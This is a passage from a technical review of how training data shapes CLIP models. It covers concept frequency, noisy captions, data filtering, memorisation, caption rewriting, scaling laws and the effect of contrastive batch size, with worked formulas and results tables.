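More descriptive captions, more varied images within each class, and more data also made CLIP's accuracy less dependent on frequency. Pairs about things outside the 1,000 classes helped too. CLIP can use these pairs, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to discard them.

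This robustness had a limit. When Wen and colleagues removed every example of some classes from ImageNet-Captions, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those classes. A model that used OpenAI's text encoder, kept frozen during training, did much better. That encoder had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, which almost certainly mentioned the missing classes, so the model could use what the encoder had learned about their names.

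### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

A common object may still be hard to recognise next to something it rarely appears with. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this using pointwise mutual information (PMI). This is the logarithm of a density ratio, calculated for two words in the same caption instead of an image and its text:

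$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Dividing by the individual frequencies separates rare pairings from rare words.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. Qu and Xie calculated it for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in LAION-400M captions. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with one other thing, and tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but this describes averages, not single images. Larger models reduced the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

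An image generator may draw unusual pairings badly, so another test used real ImageNet photos with small pictures of other objects pasted onto them, each at most a tenth of the photo's size. The gap was still 10 points, and the correlation was 0.75. Poor drawing of the main object can't explain this result, because that object came from a real photo. Training on edited photos cut the gap to one point on new edited photos but made almost no difference on the generated images.

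The results show that CLIP uses an object's surroundings as evidence. This often helps, because a lead in the picture makes it more likely that a blurry animal is a dog, but it hurts accuracy when the surroundings are misleading.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* seems to contradict this. When finding the right photo for a caption, CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones. The researchers predicted its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For objects with 1,000,000 and 100 examples, that mean is 10,000, so one rare object lowers the prediction considerably.

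The two studies use different tasks. In the retrieval study, a caption that mentions several objects gives the model several clues, and a search counts as successful if the right photo is among the first ten results. That study also treats a photo of three objects as new even if every pair of them had appeared together in training. In Qu and Xie's test, the second object is a distraction and only the model's first choice counts. CLIP can therefore combine familiar objects, but it is less reliable at naming one of them when the combination is unfamiliar.

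### How much of zero-shot ability is familiarity

Having seen the tested concepts in training explains a large part of zero-shot accuracy, but how large a part depends on the dataset. For the CC-12M model, accuracy on concepts with no matching pairs was 29% of accuracy on concepts with thousands. For the LAION-400M model, it was 73%. These figures probably overstate what the models can do without examples, because a count of zero means only that no pair turned up in both searches. Among 400 million pairs, the searches could easily have missed dozens that matched.

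Familiarity with similar objects and with the words in a concept's name probably also helps with the uncounted concepts. A model that has learned what terriers look like can make a reasonable guess about a breed that appears rarely or never in its training data. This is generalisation, but it depends on broad coverage of the surrounding subject. CLIP's failure on the classes deleted from ImageNet-Captions suggests that a small dataset doesn't provide enough coverage.

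Udandarao and colleagues are right that high scores on common objects are poor evidence that CLIP can recognise unseen concepts. Their results don't undermine zero-shot classification in OpenAI's broader sense, where the model needs no labelled examples from the new task. To measure how well CLIP handles unseen concepts, researchers would have to delete every picture and mention of those concepts from a web-scale dataset and retrain the model, which none of these studies did.

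## Mismatched captions and data filtering

Many web captions don't describe their images, yet CLIP learns from them. In theory, randomly mismatched captions don't change which caption an ideal model ranks first for an image, but only reduce the gap between its score and the others. In practice, developers who discard most of their web data before training get much better models, both because mismatched pairs harm training and because filters do more than remove them.

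### Kinds of caption error and how common they are

In a random mismatch, the text has nothing to do with the image, like the leftover "thumbnail for version as of" in ALIGN's data. In an omission, the text is true but leaves out nearly everything in the image, like the caption "From bridge near my house". In a systematic error, the same kind of image repeatedly gets the same wrong text, for example because people confuse crows with ravens.

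Udandarao and colleagues measured mismatch with the tools they had built for counting concepts. For each pair, they listed which of their 4,029 concepts the image tagger found in the picture and which appeared in the caption. If the two lists had nothing in common, they counted the pair as mismatched.

| Dataset | Mismatched pairs | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 22.0 million | 5.31% |
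| LAION-Aesthetics | 23.1 million | 14.34% |
| CC-3M | 0.6 million | 16.81% |
| CC-12M | 2.1 million | 17.25% |
| YFCC-15M | 5.4 million | 36.48% |

These figures are rough because a correct caption counts as a mismatch if it names only things outside the 4,029 concepts, and a photo of a dog on a sofa counts as a match if the caption mentions only the sofa. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 3% of CC-3M pairs are unrelated, far below 16.81%. Much of the difference probably comes from captions that fit the image without naming a listed concept.

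LAION's developers had already used OpenAI's CLIP to remove every pair whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3, so the low figure for LAION-400M doesn't describe the raw web either.

### Why random mismatches do little harm

Suppose someone takes a share e of all pairs and shuffles their captions. The shuffled pairs combine images and texts by chance, so the probability of a pair becomes

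$$p_e(x,y)=(1-e)\,p(x,y)+e\,p(x)\,p(y)$$

Shuffling doesn't change how common each image or caption is. Dividing both sides by p(x)p(y) therefore gives the new density ratio:

$$r_e(x,y)=(1-e)\,r(x,y)+e$$

In the earlier dog-and-cat example, a dog image had a ratio of 2.27 with "dog" and 0.11 with "cat". With e = 0.3, these become 1.89 and 0.37, while "sale" stays at 1. The order stays the same for any e below 1, because a larger r always gives a larger r_e. But the contrast shrinks, with the ratio for "dog" falling from about 21 times the ratio for "cat" to about 5 times.

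Zero-shot classification also tolerates shuffled captions. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier picks the class whose captions have the highest average density ratio with the image. Shuffling some of the training captions changes every class's average by the same formula, which keeps the averages in the same order.

### What the argument leaves out

The formula describes a model with unlimited data, so we can't use it to calculate how many more pairs a real model needs. In the example, shuffling 30% of the captions lowers the mutual information between images and texts from 0.36 to 0.16, a loss of more than half, although 70% of the pairs are intact.

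A simple counting argument gives a rough estimate of how many more pairs a model needs when a fraction e of the captions is shuffled. To learn that "dog" goes with dog images, the model has to detect that they occur together more often than by chance. Shuffling multiplies this excess by 1 − e but leaves the random fluctuations about as large as before. Fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so the model needs about 1/(1 − e)² times as many pairs, or about twice as many for e = 0.3. Deleting the shuffled pairs instead would reduce this to 1/(1 − e), or 1.4 times as many. A random mismatch is therefore slightly worse than no pair. Neural networks don't simply count pairs, so the exact factors won't apply to them.

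Systematic errors can change how captions rank for an image. Suppose crow photos and raven photos are equally common, and people give the wrong name 60% of the time. A crow photo is then 0.8 times as likely as the average photo to be captioned "crow", and 1.2 times as likely to be captioned "raven". A model that fits these ratios exactly will label crows as ravens, and more data with the same errors will reinforce the mistake.

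Errors in one direction are less damaging. If people call 60% of crows ravens but always name ravens correctly, "crow" appears only with crows. Its ratio with a crow photo is 2.0, compared with 0.75 for "raven", so the ideal model still labels the photo correctly.

Omissions can leave the model with nothing to learn from, as with the distance to the nearest car, but they don't reverse the order. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Text as Partial Constraint* that partial captions also make matching unstable. They gave already trained CLIP-type models several correct captions for the same image. The more the captions' embeddings differed, the more the image's position in the search results depended on which caption they used. Confident errors were most common where the model relied on details missing from the other captions.

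### More data in place of cleaner data

Google's ALIGN tested this tolerance. Jia and colleagues built its training set using the procedure behind Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), a set of about three million carefully cleaned pairs, but dropped most of the cleaning. They still removed small or very elongated images, texts shorter than three or longer than 20 words, texts with very rare words, and texts attached to many images. No step checked whether a text described its image.

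A model trained on the resulting 1.8 billion pairs scored 76.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for CLIP, and 92.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 88.9% for CLIP. Heavy cleaning is therefore not necessary for good zero-shot accuracy.

To find out how much extra data the noise costs, Jia and colleagues trained the same model on CC-3M and on random samples of ALIGN's data. They measured how often the model's first choice was the right caption for a COCO photo, and how often an ImageNet photo's nearest neighbour among the training photos had the same label:

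| Training data | Right caption found | Nearest neighbour has same label |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, cleaned | 18.9% | 48.7% |
| ALIGN, 3 million | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| ALIGN, 6 million | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| ALIGN, 12 million | 23.8% | 51.4% |

The noisy data needed between two and four times as many pairs to match the cleaned data. By the counting argument above, that would correspond to random mismatches in roughly 30% to 50% of the pairs. I wouldn't read this as an estimate of ALIGN's mismatch rate, because the two sets also differ in other ways. For example, CC-3M's captions contain no proper names, which makes their wording more uniform and probably easier to learn from.

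Noise also hurt caption matching more than it hurt the image embeddings. With three million pairs each, training on the noisy data gave less than half the caption-matching score of training on the cleaned data, but a nearest-neighbour score only seven points lower.

### Mixing data sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether collecting pairs from everywhere is the best strategy, as the small effect of bad captions might suggest. They used six sources of 5 to 15 million pairs each: YFCC, LAION, CC-12M, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder and compared their effective robustness.

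No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit posts did best on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave about the same robustness. Shutterstock sells many illustrations, so its result fits the finding that renditions in the training data account for much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings.

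Mixing data sources produced a model less robust than the better source would have given alone. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION was more robust than one trained only on YFCC but less robust than one trained only on LAION. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate robustness. More pairs can still raise a model's accuracy, but at a given accuracy, a model trained on the mixture is less robust than one trained only on the best source.

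The paper explains this with a simple linear classifier. Each training set pulls the classifier in some direction θ, and the ordinary and shifted tests have ideal directions θ₁ and θ₂. After a rescaling of the accuracies, models trained on the same source lie on a line with slope

$$\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes differ in each test. Take ρ₁ = ρ₂. If one source has cosines of 0.8 with the ordinary test and 0.4 with the shifted one, its slope is 0.5. If another has 0.6 with both, its slope is 1. An equal mixture averages the two directions, and its slope is (0.4 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.71.

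The same theoretical model suggests why filtering with CLIP might help. If an existing robust model is more likely to keep examples that agree with it, training on the filtered data moves a new model's slope towards the existing model's. In this theory, the new model can match its filter's robustness but not exceed it.

More varied training data does not always make CLIP more robust. Models trained on a mixture of Flickr and LAION photos are less robust than models trained on LAION alone, even though the mixture is more varied. Variety seems to help only when the training data includes more of what the tests contain.

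### Filtering 12.8 billion pairs

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a controlled competition in data selection. Its starting pool is 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, with explicit material and near-duplicates of test images removed. Participants choose which pairs to keep, while the model, the training code and the number of training examples stay fixed, so smaller datasets are repeated more often. At the largest scale, each model trains on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so each pair in a dataset of 1.4 billion is used about nine times.

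The most common filter computes the CLIP similarity of each image and its text and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. The researchers also tried an image-based filter. It sorted the images into 100,000 clusters by appearance and kept only the clusters closest to ImageNet's training photos. These are the results for a large CLIP model:

| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
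|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's rules | 10% | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Highest CLIP similarity | 30% | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| CLIP similarity and closeness to ImageNet | 11% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

OpenAI's model of the same size and training compute scored 75.5% on ImageNet. The unfiltered model came within about three points of that score, which supports the view that contrastive training tolerates a lot of noise. Discarding 89% of the pool still raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

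In smaller runs, removing pairs at random never helped. The gain therefore comes from which pairs remain, not from having fewer of them.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) improved the filter by training a small CLIP model on 357 million pairs with captions that people had checked. They used this model to score DataComp's pool. A large model trained on the top 15% scored 81.4% on ImageNet and averaged 66.9% on the 38 tests. A larger model, trained on data selected from a larger pool of 42 billion images, reached 84.4% on ImageNet.

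Among the models tested, a model's ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to the quality of the data it selected when used as a filter. One model scored about 30 points below OpenAI's CLIP models on ImageNet but filtered data just as well.

The filter's performance depended mainly on clean training data. Fang and colleagues took ten million pairs from CC-12M and gradually replaced them with raw web pairs. As the share of raw pairs grew, the filter's own ImageNet accuracy fell steadily, but its ability to select data collapsed once a small share had been replaced. A model trained on mismatched pairs can apparently still classify images, but it becomes much worse at recognising a mismatch. The shuffling formula suggests one reason. Random mismatches preserve how captions rank for each image, which is all that classification uses. But they narrow the gap between well-matched and badly matched pairs,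 which a filter needs in order to apply a single cut-off to every pair.

### Why filtering helps if noise is tolerable

Part of the answer is that tolerance concerns the ideal model, whereas every real model has a limited training budget. In DataComp, each mismatched pair takes the place of a useful one. If this is the main harm, filtering should matter less as the budget grows. With a tenth of the data and a smaller model, the best filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 17.2 points, from 45.9% to 63.1%. At full scale, it raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 72.3% to 79.2%. The smaller gain is consistent with this explanation, but a model with a higher starting accuracy also has less room to improve.

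Filters also change which subjects a model learns about, even when they don't check captions against images. MetaCLIP used such a filter, which capped the number of pairs for each common query. It kept about 400 million of 1.6 billion pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five points. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this capping as one step of a mathematical procedure for making queries more equally common.

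Capping doesn't change which caption an ideal model ranks first for an image. It keeps each pair with a probability that depends only on the text, so the distribution of images for a given text, p(x | y), stays the same. The ratio r(x, y) = p(x | y)/p(x) then changes only through p(x), which is the same for every caption of a given image. MetaCLIP's gain must therefore come from the limits of real training, where a model with a finite budget learns more from a picture of a rare bird than from another picture labelled "photo".

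This advantage has to outweigh the loss of data. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) used MetaCLIP's method to select half of CC-3M, which was already clean. Training on that half gave 12.9% ImageNet accuracy, compared with 11.5% for half the data chosen without the method. Training on all of CC-3M gave 17.4%, though with nearly twice the compute.

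Fang and colleagues showed that a filter can improve training data without using captions. They trained a simple image classifier to distinguish ImageNet photos from ordinary web images, then kept the web images that looked most like ImageNet. On DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 24.2%. A CLIP filter trained on CC-12M, which compares images with their captions, raised it to 28.9%. The image-only filter therefore achieved more than half of the CLIP filter's gain on ImageNet, but less than half on the average of all 38 tests (29.2%, against 25.8% without a filter and 33.5% with CLIP). This suggests that checking captions matters more for general ability than for ImageNet.

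### Filters that favour the benchmarks

The ImageNet-like filter raises a problem for the whole approach, because if developers select training data for its resemblance to a test, a higher score on that test partly reflects that selection.

DataComp's text-based filter keeps only English captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class. On a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, the filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered the average score for retrieving matching images and captions from 41.9% to 35.2%. Captions selected for class names are evidently poor training for matching images with full sentences.

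Fang and colleagues' best filter had a similar bias, because they fine-tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet and two retrieval benchmarks, COCO and Flickr30k. Fine-tuning the filter raised the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data from 62.4% to 67.8%, but raised its average over the 38 tests by only one point. By my calculation, about two thirds of that point came from ImageNet and its six shifted versions, which are among the 38 tests. The gain on VTAB, a varied group of other classification tasks, was 0.4 points.

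*Filter Like You Test* (2025) reproduced the *Data Filtering Networks* result at a smaller scale. The same kind of fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 29.7% to 34.2% and the average from 33.3% to 34.8%. Fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet alone gave 33.3% on ImageNet and an average of 34.3%, so most of the benefit came from ImageNet's own training images.

The final models never trained on ImageNet's labels, so their ImageNet scores still count as zero-shot in OpenAI's sense, but the labels influenced which data the models trained on. Someone with an unusual task, such as sorting tissue samples, therefore shouldn't expect to gain as much from these filters as the ImageNet scores suggest.

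### Memorised captions

Unlike the ideal model, a real model can also memorise a wrong caption. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by training two CLIP models on nearly the same data, but including the pair being tested in only one model's training set. For each model, they compared how similar the pair's image and text are to each other with how similar they are to unrelated texts and images. The memorisation score is how much larger this difference is for the model trained on the pair.

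They trained mainly on COCO and shuffled the captions of 500 out of 5,000 pairs. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586. The other 4,500 averaged 0.440, and would have averaged 0.438 without any shuffling. The model apparently stored the wrong captions as exceptions, with little effect on how it treated the remaining pairs.

Memorising these pairs still did some harm. When Wang and colleagues removed the 100 most memorised pairs from COCO and retrained the model, its linear probe accuracy on ImageNet improved sharply. Removing more than about 400 to 800 left the model worse off than removing the same number at random. On a sample of 75,000 pairs from CC-3M, that threshold was between 1,600 and 3,200.

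Their explanation is that the model memorises both wrong captions and unusual but correct examples. Removing the wrong captions helps, but the model learns about rare subjects from the unusual examples, and a filter that removes everything that is difficult for the model would discard those too. These experiments used tiny datasets, and most repeated every pair many times, which makes memorising easier. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern of wrong and unusual pairs when the model trained on each pair only once, but they didn't test anything near the scale of OpenAI's data.

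Han and colleagues fine-tune a trained CLIP model to unlearn its worst training pairs, since retraining a large model without them would take a lot of compute. In each batch, they treat the pairs with the lowest matching probability as mismatched and train the model to push apart the image and caption in each of these pairs. They report better zero-shot results, with less compute, than an earlier method that trains a noise-resistant model from scratch.

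### Rewriting captions

Filtering discards an image along with its bad caption, while rewriting the caption keeps the image, which matters most when the image shows something rare. *BLIP* trains one network to write a new caption for each web image and another to remove any caption, original or new, that doesn't match its image. It then trains a new model on the remaining pairs and on images with human-written captions.

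The comparison on YFCC photos showed that replacing poor titles with BLIP's captions can greatly improve the image embeddings. Using several captions per image may help further, since each leaves out different details. Yu and colleagues prove that, if captions are noisy versions of a shared meaning, the error in the average of K captions shrinks roughly as 1/√K. In Wang and colleagues' COCO experiments, using five human captions instead of one lowered the memorisation score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised linear-probe accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. The gain is small relative to the reported uncertainty of almost a point on each figure. Captions generated by GPT-3.5 from CLIP's embedding of each image gave nearly the same results as human ones.

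Rewriting captions can also turn random errors into systematic ones. A captioning network that can't recognise a dish may describe every photo of it as "a plate of meat", even if some of the original captions named it. The name would then be missing from the new training data. Keeping the original caption whenever it matches the image, as BLIP does, reduces this risk.

### Choosing pairs by more than their match

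Recent work suggests that image-text similarity can identify bad pairs but is a poor way to rank the good ones. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (Go, Lee and Choi, 2026) trained CLIP on CC-3M after removing increasing shares of the pairs with the lowest similarity scores. Accuracy on SugarCrepe, the test with slightly altered captions, was 57.7% with all the data, 58.3% with the top 70% and 57.9% with the top 50%. Stricter filtering therefore stopped helping, although the differences are tiny and each figure comes from a single training run.

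Their explanation is that one obvious object can give a pair a high score. A photo of a dog on a red sofa matches "a dog on a red sofa" well, but it might match almost as well if the caption named some other piece of furniture. To check, they replace one word of the caption T with a meaningless one to get T̃ and calculate the drop in similarity to the image I:

$$\Delta=s(I,T)-s(I,\tilde T)$$

If replacing "sofa" barely changes the score, that word contributes little to the match. Go and colleagues took the top 70% of pairs and kept those with the largest average drops in score, until they had half of the original data. The resulting model scored 1.9 points higher on a test of relations between objects than one trained on all the data, and 1.0 point higher than one trained on the half with the highest similarity.

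CC-3M was already clean, so its best cut-off doesn't apply to raw web data, where DataComp and Fang et al. got their best results with much stricter filters. The scores also come from OpenAI's CLIP, and a phrase that doesn't affect its scores could still be a correct and useful description.

In *INFCLIP*, Ki and Chung (2026) found a similar limit for zero-shot classification. They sorted pairs by CLIP similarity and trained a separate model on each successive 10% of the ranking. Pairs from the middle of the ranking produced better models than the highest-scoring pairs. Ki and Chung suggest that pairs with very high scores are often trivial or repetitive.

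Their alternative estimates how much training on pair i would help the model match a target pair t. One of the score's four terms is

$$p_{ii}\,p_{tt}\,(f_i\cdot f_t)(\bar g_i\cdot\bar g_t),\qquad \bar g_i=g_i-\sum_k p_{ik}\,g_k$$

Here f and g are image and text embeddings, and p_ik is the probability that image i belongs to text k. The term is large when each image matches its own text well, the two images are similar, and their texts differ from competing texts in similar ways. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, p_ii is often almost 1, which makes ḡ_i almost zero and the score useless. Ki and Chung therefore calculate the score at a temperature of 0.1.

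To test the score, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of CC-3M and retrained the model. ImageNet accuracy fell from 16.4% to 9.2%. Removing the 10% with the highest CLIP similarity lowered it only to 14.9%, about the same as removing 10% at random (15.0%). The new score identifies pairs that matter for ImageNet. But it is higher for pairs that resemble the target examples, and the top-ranked pairs tend to show things related to ImageNet's classes. Removing them would lower ImageNet accuracy even if they were no more useful than other pairs for learning anything else.

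## What more data, larger models and larger batches buy

Developers can also improve a CLIP model by using more pairs, larger encoders or longer training. On common benchmarks, the gains are regular enough to predict from smaller runs. They shrink as models grow, and some tasks benefit far more than others.

### Fitting a scaling law by hand

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources spent on training it. The simplest version is a power law:

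$$\mathrm{error}(C)=\beta\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is the training compute, and researchers fit β and α to measurements. Taking logarithms gives log error = log β − α log C, so a plot of error against compute is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues trained CLIP models of many sizes on DataComp's best 1.4 billion pairs. These are three of the largest, each trained on about three billion examples, counting repeats. A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations.

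| Image encoder | Compute (GFLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 4.07 × 10¹¹ | 76.1% | 0.239 |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | 5.18 × 10¹¹ | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| Huge, 14-pixel patches | 11.4 × 10¹¹ | 78.4% | 0.216 |

Two points are enough to find α. From the first row to the last, compute grows 2.80 times and the error shrinks to 0.904 of its value, so

$$\alpha=-\frac{\ln 0.904}{\ln 2.80}=\frac{0.101}{1.030}\approx 0.098$$

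The middle row can serve as a check on the formula, which gives an error of 0.239 × (5.18/4.07)^−0.098 = 0.233. The measured error is 0.234. Extrapolating the formula to 21.4 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs gives an error of 0.203, or 79.7% accuracy. A DataComp model trained with that much compute scored 79.2%.

An exponent of 0.098 means that doubling the compute removes about 7% of the remaining errors. Halving the error would take more than 1,000 times as much compute.

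### The training data changes the slope

The first reproducible scaling laws for CLIP came from Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They trained models on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, and fitted power laws to the best result at each level of compute. They also fitted lines to OpenAI's own models. A larger exponent means that the error falls faster:

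| Test | Exponent, LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Shifted versions of ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Image retrieval, COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Image retrieval, Flickr30k | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Training with ten times the compute cuts ImageNet errors by about 22% for models trained on LAION and 31% for OpenAI's models. The LAION models see the larger percentage cut in errors when the task is to find the image that matches a caption.

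The OpenAI and LAION models had the same architectures and nearly the same training procedure, so Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the difference. OpenAI's search queries covered ImageNet's classes, while LAION's developers kept pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as well matched, which may suit retrieval better. Cherti and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying how the pairs were selected. OpenAI's trend lines are also fitted to only three Vision Transformers, although its older ResNet models showed the same pattern.

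More data helps only if the model trains long enough to use it. This table gives the average accuracy of a small model on 35 classification tasks:

| Examples seen in training | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 38.1% | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| 13 billion | 42.3% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| 34 billion | 42.1% | 46.4% | 50.7% |

When the model trained on 13 billion examples, counting repeats, it did no better with a dataset of 2 billion pairs than with one of 400 million. When it trained on 34 billion, it did 4.3 points better with the larger dataset. Training for longer on the smaller datasets gained almost nothing, because the model was only repeating pairs it had already trained on many times. Researchers who increased only the data, or only the training time, could therefore have concluded that scaling had stopped working.

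### Adding a captioning loss

Nezhurina and colleagues used many more measurements to compare CLIP with MaMMUT, a model that also learns to write captions. MaMMUT runs its text network twice for each pair, once to embed the whole text for the contrastive loss and once to predict the text word by word while attending to the image. The researchers trained 15 sizes of each model on 1.28 million to 3 billion examples.

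They fitted a more flexible curve:

$$\mathrm{error}(C)=A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

B keeps the error near chance level when there is almost no training, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. On DataComp, the fits were:

| Model | α, ImageNet | Floor, ImageNet | α, COCO retrieval | Floor, COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.227 | 11.1% | 0.230 | 21.6% |
| MaMMUT | 0.233 | 7.6% | 0.263 | 21.2% |

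These exponents describe only the error above the floor, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Subtracting a floor of 0.111 from the errors in the hand calculation would have raised its exponent from 0.098 to 0.19 for the same measurements.

CLIP was better at low compute, but MaMMUT overtook it somewhere between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs on all three datasets, for both classification and retrieval. Training a large CLIP model on about 600 million examples takes about 10¹¹ GFLOPs. A comparison of small models alone would have favoured CLIP, even though MaMMUT was better at higher compute.

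When Nezhurina and colleagues trained SigLIP, which uses a sigmoid loss, on the same data as CLIP, it scaled about as well as CLIP or slightly worse. The high scores of Google's SigLIP models are therefore probably due more to their private data and long training than to the change of loss.

They also ranked the datasets, each with about 1.4 billion pairs. Re-LAION is a version of LAION with additional safety filtering, and DFN is the data that Fang and colleagues selected with their filtering network.

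- On ImageNet, DFN came first, DataComp second and Re-LAION third.
- On COCO retrieval, DFN again came first, while DataComp and Re-LAION were about equal.

The order was the same for CLIP and MaMMUT. The evidence for DFN is weaker because its runs stopped at 300 million examples. DFN's developers had also fine-tuned their filter on the training sets of ImageNet and COCO, the two benchmarks in this ranking.

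### How good the predictions are

Nezhurina and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to the runs that used less compute and predicting the results of those that used more. They predicted that the huge CLIP model would score 77.9% on ImageNet, and it scored 78.4%. A plain power law, which has no floor, predicted 80.5%. Such a law can therefore work over a short range, as in the hand calculation, but overestimate accuracy over a longer one.

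They then trained a large MaMMUT model on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats. The curve predicted 82.0%, with a 95% interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model scored 80.3%. They attribute the shortfall to repetition. The curve came from runs that used each pair at most about twice, while this run used each of its 1.4 billion pairs about nine times.

Repetition probably did some harm, but it may not explain the whole difference. DataComp's CLIP model trained on the same pairs, repeated just as often, and fell only 0.4 points short of its prediction. Nezhurina and colleagues also fitted a curve based on the number of examples instead of compute. For the same compute budget, that curve predicts 79.9% for MaMMUT (interval 79.5% to 80.4%). This interval doesn't overlap with the one from the compute-based curve, although both curves come from the same set of experiments. The intervals account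 for measurement noise but not for a wrong choice of formula.

### One hundred billion pairs

The largest test of data size avoids heavy repetition by using far more pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so it used each pair in the smallest set 100 times and each pair in the full set once. These are the results for their largest model:

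| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO photo | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Naming household objects worldwide (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Naming landmarks | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Guessing where a household photo was taken | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Finding the Bengali caption for a photo | 11.8% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

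Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference (p = 0.9) on the established benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content, but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002).

Most of that cultural gain came from tests of guessing locations. Those tests give a classifier ten labelled images per place, so they measure what the image embeddings contain rather than zero-shot classification. On the zero-shot tests, where the model names objects and landmarks from around the world, the gain was about one point or less. The extra data evidently taught the model what homes in different countries look like, but helped it much less in recognising the objects in them.

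Less common languages also gained. Bengali accounts for about 0.11% of the data, or roughly 1 million pairs in the smallest set, 11 million in the middle one and 110 million in the full set. The largest jump came with the first tenfold increase. In the second-largest model, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs added 2.6 points for Bengali and 0.8 for English. Wang and colleagues also raised the share of seven rare languages to 1% each, which improved retrieval in those languages considerably but slightly reduced performance in the common ones.

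Contrastive models can exceed the ImageNet plateau. The fitted curve for this model levels off at 76.7% even with unlimited training on the full set, yet the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 85.0% after training on 10 billion images. Wang and colleagues used unfiltered multilingual data, smaller encoders and a shortcut that discarded half of each image's patches. In that set-up, more raw pairs added little. A CLIP-based filter raised scores on the Western benchmarks but lowered them on the cultural ones.

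### How many negatives are enough

A larger batch gives each pair more negatives, but this seems to matter little beyond CLIP's original batch size. When Cherti and colleagues roughly doubled batches of 32,000 to 45,000 pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points, so most of that gain could be due to chance.

The ideal score is the same at any batch size. A real model, however, has to learn from a limited sample of mismatched texts, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of how an image compares with texts in general. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* calculates how this affects the gap between the loss on the training sample and the loss over all possible data. With n true pairs and a pool of m negatives that all the pairs share, the gap is at most about

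$$\frac{K_1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{K_2}{\sqrt m}$$

where K₁ and K₂ depend on the network and the temperature and vary only slowly with n and m. Earlier bounds grew with the number of negatives, which contradicted practice. Here, more negatives reduce the second term until the first one dominates. Ignoring the constants, 10 million pairs and 100,000 negatives give terms of 0.0003 and 0.003, so adding negatives helps a lot. Once m reaches 10 million, the terms are equal, and further improvement requires more pairs as well.

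If every image instead had its own independent negatives, the second term would shrink in proportion to 1/m. The terms would then balance when m is about √n, or roughly 3,200 negatives for 10 million pairs.

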